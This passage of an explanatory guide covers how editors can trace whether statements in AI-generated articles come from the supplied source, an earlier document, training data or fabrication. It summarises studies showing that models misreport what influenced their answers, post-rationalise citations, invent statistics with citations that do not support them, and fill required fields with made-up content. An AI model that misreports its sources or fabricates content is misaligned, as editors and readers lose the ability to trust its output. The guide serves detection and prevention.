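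These rates don't measure how many citations in an ordinary article are post-rationalised either. The true rate would be lower because normally nobody adds misleading words to the sources. But the test misses cases where a model answers from memory and keeps citing the right passage throughout. A citation that moves doesn't show that the answer came from memory, because the model may have read Ledger's name in the article about him and then attached the wrong citation.

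Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that some of the moves could count as following instructions, because the prompt limited the model to the passages and the altered passage contained some of the answer's words. They did not check by hand how often this explanation fits.

#### Training for correct answers

Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search learned by trial and error, with rewards for final answers that software could verify. Khan and Bhuyan found that this training did not measurably improve the faithfulness of the models' citations. Search-R1 and ReSearch were statistically indistinguishable from the base model on all four sets. R-Search had a higher rate than the base model on every set, but the difference was statistically significant only on RAGTruth, where it was 3.0 percentage points.

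The study could have missed a moderate improvement. It was large enough to detect a change of about seven points, and on Natural Questions the result for Search-R1 is compatible with a change between a fall of 6.9 points and a rise of 4.2. A fall of 6.9 points would have halved the base model's rate. The models also had to answer from fixed passages instead of searching as they had in training, and they might cite differently when they choose what to read.

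Still, there was little reason to expect an improvement, because the rewards didn't depend on the citations.

### Telling its own words from the user's

If an editor asks the model whether it used the Alder article, the model must distinguish what the user supplied from what it wrote itself to answer truthfully. People have a similar ability to tell what they perceived from what they imagined, which psychologists call *reality monitoring*. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, July 2026) tested six open models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families for this ability.

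The models worked with pairs of words. Sometimes the user supplied both words and the model copied the second. Otherwise the user supplied only the first, and the model made up the second. The model then had to say whether the second word came from the user or from itself. In one experiment, this question came immediately, as part of the same task. In the other, the model completed 10 or 20 pairs and then answered questions about their sources in the same conversation. In some runs, the model was also told after each response whether it was right.

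| When the question came | Correct about its own words | Correct about the user's words |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 100% | from about chance to 100%, depending on the model |
| After a delay, without feedback | 38.5% | 76.3% |
| After a delay, with feedback | 56.7% | 56.5% |

The perfect score is not very impressive, because the model had only just written the word. After the delay, the models without feedback credited most of their own words to the user. Their average over the two kinds of word was about 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of the 76.3% therefore comes from a general tendency to answer "the user". Llama 3.3 70B was an exception and could tell the two apart fairly well. Feedback made Gemma 3 12B systematically reverse its answers.

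Some of the early mistakes about the source of the user's words began with copying errors, before the model was asked about the source. When a model wrote a different word instead of copying the user's, it was much more likely to get the source wrong. After the delay, copying errors no longer explained most of the mistakes.

In the delayed test, the models' confidence did not help identify mistakes. On a six-point scale, average confidence differed by only 0.001 points between right and wrong answers.

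The delay's large effect is surprising, because the earlier exchanges were part of the same conversation and the models could in principle have looked up who had supplied each word. However, Ranjan and colleagues left the context length at the software's default, so the software may have cut off the beginning of some longer conversations. If so, part of the decline was due to missing text rather than the models' failure to use text they had.

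The results are a reason to doubt a model that says of the Birch article, "the 4 MB limit was in the document you gave me". The figure may have come from the model's own Alder article. But the percentages don't carry over to articles, because a single word has little to identify its source, whereas the Alder article is long and names its product repeatedly. The experiment also didn't test whether models knew what had influenced them. A model could correctly report that it wrote the Alder article and still be wrong about whether it used that article for Birch.

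### Asking what the model relied on

A model's report about where a statement came from can depend on internal values it stored earlier, as well as on a new comparison of the texts. Afendulev and colleagues had four open models read a one-sentence document, answer a factual question and then report whether the answer came from the document or from their own knowledge. After the answer, the researchers deleted or replaced the model's stored internal values for the document, and the report never changed. When they replaced the values for the question and answer with those from a run with a different type of document, every report changed to match that run, although the words of the question and answer were identical.

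The model's report therefore depended on traces left by the process of answering. This doesn't show that such reports are reliable, because the researchers used only runs in which the original report was the expected one. It does suggest that an editor should ask the model in the original conversation. If the editor pastes the Birch article into a new conversation, those traces won't be there, because the model processes the article without the same documents before it. Even in the original conversation, asking the model to choose between "document" and "own knowledge" wouldn't tell the editor whether a statement came from the Birch document or the Alder article.

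Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, compared such reports with a removal test. They gave eleven frontier models questions along with a user's suggested answer, and told the models to end with a line stating what they had relied on. They then asked each question four times without the suggestion. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when the suggestion was present, but at most once in the four runs without it. They counted it as making no difference if the model didn't give that answer when the suggestion was present, or gave it in at least three of the runs without it. The table shows six of the models.

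| Model | Credited an influential suggestion | Credited a suggestion that made no difference | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 66% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 4% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 54% |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 1% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 50% |

None of the eleven models scored above 66% on a test where guessing would score 50%. Most of them did not mention suggestions that had changed their answers, while GPT-5 mini credited suggestions almost regardless of their effect.

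An admission can still be useful evidence. For GPT-6.1 Sol, an admission has a likelihood ratio of 17/4, or about 4, so it would raise the probability that a suggestion had mattered from 20% to about 50%. A denial has a ratio of 83/96, or about 0.86, and would lower the probability only from 20% to 18%. If reports about earlier articles were similar, "I took that from the Alder article" would be a useful lead, but "I used only the Birch document" would be very weak evidence.

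A model's accuracy about its sources may depend on the kind of information. When answer keys in its system instructions influenced its answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro credited them 92% of the time, compared with 8% for influential suggestions from users. Zhou and colleagues used questions with short answers, so they didn't test whether models can identify the sources of individual details in a long article.

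In tests on smaller open models, a crude text comparison did better than the models' own reports. The rule attributed an answer to the suggestion whenever the two matched, and its balanced accuracy was 76% to 89%. It worked because a model seldom gives a particular wrong answer unless someone suggests it. For correct suggestions, which a model might have given anyway, the rule was close to guessing for the Qwen models. Similarly, a match is probably better evidence of carryover for a distinctive figure from Alder than for "Birch uses Raft", which a model might have written anyway.

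Training a model directly on this task can improve its reports. Zhou and colleagues took models' own responses, replaced the final line with one that matched the removal test, and trained the models on the edited responses. Qwen3 8B's balanced accuracy on user suggestions rose from 49% to 86%. Its reports improved less for kinds of information missing from the training, and an earlier version trained only on user suggestions became worse at reporting its use of search results. The trained model still made mistakes in about one response in six across the kinds tested. The researchers warn that users may take a model's report that it relied on nothing as proof, and recommend rerunning the model without each piece of information when the stakes are high.

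## How should a suspect article be investigated?

An investigation should begin with the text the model received, because one missing or wrong file can explain most of the errors in an article. If the application sent Alder's specification instead of Birch's, an editor who didn't check the input could spend hours tracing individual statements before finding the mistake. The next steps depend on whether the editor has only the article and its source, also has the full session record, or can run the model again as well.

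### With only the article and the source

At this level the editor can look for signs of a problem but can't see what reached the model. The editor can copy the text out of a PDF to check whether the file contains readable text and whether its tables stay intact, though the application may have converted the file differently. If the article is generic throughout, with no details specific to the Birch document, the model probably never received that document.

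The editor then splits the article into statements and checks each one against the source. An unsupported number may have been calculated from other numbers in the source, so the editor should try the obvious calculations. The editor should also look for leftovers from another document, such as a link to another product's manual or a feature that Birch doesn't have. An unexplained mention of "Alder" is strong evidence of contamination, even if the editor has never seen the Alder article.

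At this level, an investigator can usually conclude only whether the source supports each statement. The Birch document supports the statements about the 24 hours and Raft, but not the other three. That is enough to decide what to publish, because an editor can remove an unsupported statement without knowing where it came from. But it doesn't show that the model invented the 4 MB limit.

### With the session record

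A complete record contains everything the application sent to the model, including system instructions, earlier messages, summaries, retrieved notes and the converted text of each attachment. An exported chat may contain much less. For example, it may include an attachment's name but not the text the software extracted from it.

The editor should first compare the recorded source with the original file, checking the version number for signs of an old copy, the tables for a bad conversion, and the last line for a cut-off document. The editor should then list every other document in the record and compare the article's statements with each of them, replacing the product names as described earlier.

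A complete record can also rule out copying. If "1.2 million" doesn't appear in it in any form, the model may have calculated the figure, reproduced it from its training data or made it up.

An investigator can conclude from the record, at most, that a detail was available to the model in one document and not in another. How strongly this suggests recycling depends on how unusual the detail is. A limit of 4 MB is common enough to be a coincidence, but a limit of 4.37 MB would be very hard to explain without the Alder article.

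### With a model the editor can rerun

Before removing anything from the original context, the editor should run it unchanged several times. If none of 20 new articles mentions a 4 MB limit, the editor can't learn anything by removing the Alder article, because the rate is already zero. The provider may have changed the model, or the suspect article may have been an unusual result.

If the limit reappears, the editor can replace the Alder article with filler, and then with a copy that has a different figure. These tests are worth the effort only when the origin matters, for instance because other clients' articles may have the same problem. The editor can decide whether to delete one sentence without generating 40 new articles.

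At most, these tests show that the Alder article made the model more likely to state the limit. In the earlier example, the limit appeared in 9 of 20 articles with Alder and none of 20 without it. This is strong evidence that Alder has an effect in this set-up, but weaker evidence that the limit in the original article came from Alder. The true rate without Alder could be as high as 17%. If it is, and the rate with Alder is 45%, more than a third of the articles that state the limit might have stated it without Alder. Changing Alder's figure to 7 MB helps to settle this, because it shows how often the model still writes 4 MB.

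### From findings to verdicts

The decision table assumes that the model received the complete, correct source. If it didn't, the editor should supply the right file and have the model write the article again before tracing anything.

| Source supports it | Earlier article matches | Further finding | Verdict on origin | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | A changed value in the source appears in new articles | Supplied source | Keep it |
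| Yes | Yes | None that separates the two | Undecided | Keep it |
| No | Yes | The claim disappears without the earlier article and follows a changed figure | Earlier article | Remove it and check the session's other articles |
| No | Yes | The claim is as common without the earlier article | Undecided: training, chance or a copy that the editor missed | Remove it or find another source |
| No | No | The model repeats it without documents, and a reliable outside source confirms it | Probably parametric knowledge | Keep it if the task allows outside knowledge |
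| No | No | The figure varies between runs, and no outside source gives it | Probably fabrication | Remove it |

For the Birch article, suppose that the reruns gave the results in the fourth column.

| Statement | Article and source | Session record | Reruns | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | supported | only the Birch document gives this value | new articles follow a changed value | supplied source |
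| 4 MB | unsupported | matches the Alder article | 9 of 20 with Alder, 0 of 20 with filler | earlier article |
| Raft | supported | both documents match | 19 of 20 follow the Birch document when the two disagree | undecided |
| 1.2 million a second | unsupported | appears nowhere | a different figure in most runs without documents | probably fabrication |
| Majority vote | unsupported | appears nowhere | appears in most runs without documents | probably parametric knowledge |

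The editor has used every available test and still cannot tell where "Birch uses Raft" came from. The reruns show only what the model does when the documents conflict, and in the original session they agreed. The editor can still publish the statement because the source supports it.

The verdict on the throughput figure is only probable because varying figures don't rule out a real memory. The editor should remove the figure either way. The statement about majority votes is correct, as the editor could confirm in a published description of Raft, but it should also be removed if the client asked for an article based only on the document.

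### Checking a sample

An article of several hundred statements may be too long to check in full. Suppose an editor checks 15 statements chosen at random and finds that the source supports all of them. If a share $u$ of all the statements is unsupported, the chance of this result is about $(1-u)^{15}$. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

$$u = 1 - 0.05^{1/15} \approx 0.18.$$

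If a check of 15 statements finds no errors, up to about 18% of the article's statements may still be unsupported, or 54 in an article with 300. Checking 29 statements without finding an error would lower this limit to 10%, and checking 59 would lower it to 5%. If one of the original 15 is unsupported, the limit rises to about 28%.

The limit is tighter for a short article, because 15 statements are a larger part of it. If an article has 40 statements and a sample of 15 is clean, at most five of the 40 are unsupported, at the same confidence. Sampling also exposes a very bad article quickly. In the longer Birch article, where the source doesn't support 24 of the 40 statements, a random sample of three would include at least one unsupported statement about 94% of the time.

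These calculations work only if every statement has the same chance of selection. An editor who picks statements by eye may choose those that are easy to find in the source, which are also the most likely to be right. Checking the first 15 can also mislead, since the model may have received only the first half of the document. Numbering the statements and having software pick numbers at random avoids both problems. The calculations also assume that the editor judges each statement correctly.

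The editor should check every specific number and name, not only those in the sample. A sample of 15 from 40 statements would miss the 4 MB limit 62.5% of the time, and a developer could lose messages because of that one figure. Numbers and names are also quick to search for and often help trace where the content came from. The editor should leave these results out of the estimate from the sample, because numbers may be wrong more or less often than other statements.

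### Articles written by several agents

Some systems divide the work among several agents, which are models with separate instructions and tools. One agent may search for documents, another may take notes, and a third may write the article. An error in the article could have come from any of them.

To find the agent responsible, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compared each agent's output with what that agent had received. Their method starts with a faulty sentence in the final report. If the last agent's input supports the sentence and its citations, the method moves back to the agent that produced the input, and continues until it finds a mistake or reaches an original document. It distinguishes four kinds of mistake:

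- *Hallucination*: the agent's input doesn't fully support the sentence.
- *Uncited input reliance*: the sentence depends on input that had no citation.
- *Uncited output*: the input had citations, but the agent's sentence has none.
- *Insufficient citations*: the sentence has some of the citations it needs but not all.

Suppose a note-taking agent read both queue documents and wrote "Birch limits messages to 4 MB", and the writing agent copied the note with its citation. An investigator would trace the claim back through the writing agent and stop at the note-taking agent.

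Hirsch and colleagues applied the method to three open-source research systems on 20 questions. The table shows the agents responsible for most of the errors. The *orchestrator* is the main agent, which assembles the final report.

| System | Agent | Sampled sentences with a mistake | Share of final-report errors traced to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| AI-Q | Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
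| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| MS-Agent | Reporter | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | 92.5% | 100% |

AI-Q's researcher made mistakes more than twice as often as its orchestrator but received much less of the blame, partly because many of an agent's sentences never reach the final report. The trace also stops at the first mistake it finds while working backward, so if the researcher invented a claim and the orchestrator then dropped its citation, only the orchestrator would get the blame. Ha and colleagues' study of memory errors had the opposite bias, because it assigned each error to the earliest stage that failed. An editor who wants to fix the system should therefore keep tracing after the first mistake.

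Hallucinations made up about 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports and 95% of those in TrajectoryKit's, where the orchestrator often invented a precise statistic and cited a source that didn't contain it. Hirsch and colleagues suspect the difference arose because TrajectoryKit ran a small model at every stage, but they did not test the same system with different models.

People who classified 50 sentences from AI-Q by hand agreed with the method's label 76% of the time. That agreement is high enough to show which part of a system needs work, but an editor should read the inputs before blaming an agent for a particular sentence.

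#### Following errors through the research

*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) traces errors through the planning, searching and summarising that precede a report. Its benchmark, DeepHalluBench, has 100 tasks, most chosen because two other research systems had hallucinated heavily on them, so error rates on it are higher than an ordinary user should expect.

When a cited document doesn't support a claim, the method searches the other documents the system retrieved. The error is a *misattribution* if one of them supports the claim and a *fabrication* if none does. Across six systems, 9.8% to 15.1% of claims were fabrications and 7.5% to 21.4% were misattributions. Salesforce's system had the most misattributions but one of the lower fabrication rates, so counting bad citations would have been a poor way to estimate how much each system invented.

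This search has a similar limit to the comparison with the Alder article. The statement about majority votes would count as a fabrication because no retrieved document contains it. A claim from a document that the system read but didn't list would also count as a fabrication.

Zhan and colleagues also linked errors to later errors that depended on them. For Google's Gemini and OpenAI's system, more than 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the first third of the process. This is partly expected, since an early error has more later steps to affect, but it is still a reason to read the record from the beginning when an article has many errors. For a single bad sentence, tracing backwards is quicker.

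### Preventing the problem

#### A new conversation for each article

The easiest precaution is to start a new conversation for each article. Huang and colleagues provide indirect support for this, having found that models often did as well with much less history. The user has to repeat instructions about style and audience, but a saved brief can supply these if it contains no facts about other products.

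A new conversation is also safer than asking for corrections in the old one. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Correction*, gave two Gemini 2.5 models ambiguous requests and then clarified them. In one example, a user asks for help with a memo for a "review", and the assistant assumes a board meeting. When the user explains that the memo is for engineers investigating a failure, the assistant adds the causes of the failure but keeps the tone of a board presentation.

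Replacing the conversation with a summary raised the average score for such leftovers from 0.177 to 0.228, although the models completed slightly more tasks. In a smaller test, telling the model to discard its earlier assumptions and rebuild the answer lowered the score from 0.100 to zero. Lin and colleagues warn that this doesn't show that a simple instruction solves the problem in general. Also, one of the two tested models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the answers. The study looked at misunderstood requests, but if an editor asked the model to delete "4 MB", it might similarly remove the figure and keep Alder's heading.

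#### No stored memory

A new conversation doesn't help if the application adds saved notes to it, so the user should also switch off stored memory. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models and found that irrelevant memories inappropriately affected the answers in a median of 53% of cases. The researchers had searched for combinations of memories and questions that caused failures, so the everyday rate is probably much lower. The memories were also personal facts, such as details of a user's health or work, rather than product specifications.

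Removing memories can make a model fail at questions that require them. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, tested a filter that kept only memories similar to the question. The rate of inappropriate influence fell from 56.2% to 24.4%, but the models' failure rate on questions that required a memory rose from 23.3% to 71.3%. For a single article based on a supplied document, removing memories may do little harm. It does more harm when a publisher updates the same manual every year, because a system without memory can't detect that this year's Birch document contradicts last year's.

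If a publisher does keep memory, it needs to check notes before storing them. Bakkali and Merimi (2026), in *Amnesia by Design, Memory By Necessity*, give a formula for the probability that at least one wrong note is in storage after $k$ documents:

$$P = 1 - (1 - e\,a)^k,$$

where $e$ is the probability that the system misreads something in a document and $a$ is the probability that the check accepts the mistake. If $e$ is 5% and there is no check, $P$ reaches 92% after 50 documents. A check that catches four mistakes out of five lowers it to about 40%. The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that nobody removes them later. Even a good check only slows the build-up, so old notes need occasional review.

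Bakkali and Merimi also propose testing whether memory is worth keeping by giving a system the same new task with its processed memory, with a searchable store of the old documents, and with neither. If the system does as well with the searchable store as with its memory, the publisher can keep the original documents without storing the system's own notes about them.

#### Labelled documents

Labeling memories is a weaker safeguard than removing them. Hannoon and colleagues had a model sort stored memories under headings such as "Health" and "Finance", and let it add its own. Across seven models, this lowered the rate at which memories inappropriately influenced responses by an average of 8.8 percentage points, without making the models worse at using helpful memories. Most of the problem remained. For example, one model's rate fell only from 80% to 66.5%.

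The headings worked best when each memory clearly belonged to one subject. Alder and Birch would both go under "message queues", so their labels should give the product's name, the version and the document's role in the task. These details take almost no effort to add, but nobody in that study tested labels on two documents about similar products.

#### Saved inputs

Most of the investigation described here is impossible without a saved copy of the exact text sent to the model, although saving it doesn't prevent errors. Hirsch and colleagues used their systems' logs to identify web addresses that the systems had never retrieved, and to read each page as the agent saw it. Zhan and colleagues had to reconstruct the commercial systems' process from web pages. Grok's page didn't show its planning, so they couldn't measure three of their six error rates for Grok.

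The record should include the converted documents, retrieved notes, model version and settings. It takes up storage and may contain clients' confidential material, so a publisher has to control who can read it and decide when to delete it. The publisher also has to keep old records out of any search index that supplies text for new articles, because they could contaminate those articles.

#### Permission to leave a section empty

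The instructions should tell the model that it may leave a section empty, and the template should allow this. In Usman's tests, GPT-5.5 invented content every time a form had only required fields and never when each field allowed "insufficient evidence" or an empty value. The same option had little effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which still invented content 90% of the time, so a publisher has to test the option on the model it uses.

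The type of field also affects whether a model invents content. When GPT-5.5 filled in a required form about a support call with no transcript, it invented the customer's mood in all 20 trials because the mood field offered only fixed choices. It never invented a quotation, because it could write "no quote available" in the text field. A throughput cell is therefore safer if it accepts words as well as numbers.

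Even the best model in *From Handwriting to Structured Data* (2026), a test of reading handwritten forms, filled in 7% of the fields that were empty on paper. The opposite error is also possible. On DeepHalluBench's single-answer questions, the Salesforce system correctly rejected 80% of the unanswerable ones but answered none of the answerable ones correctly. An editor who permits empty sections should check that the Birch document has nothing to put in them.
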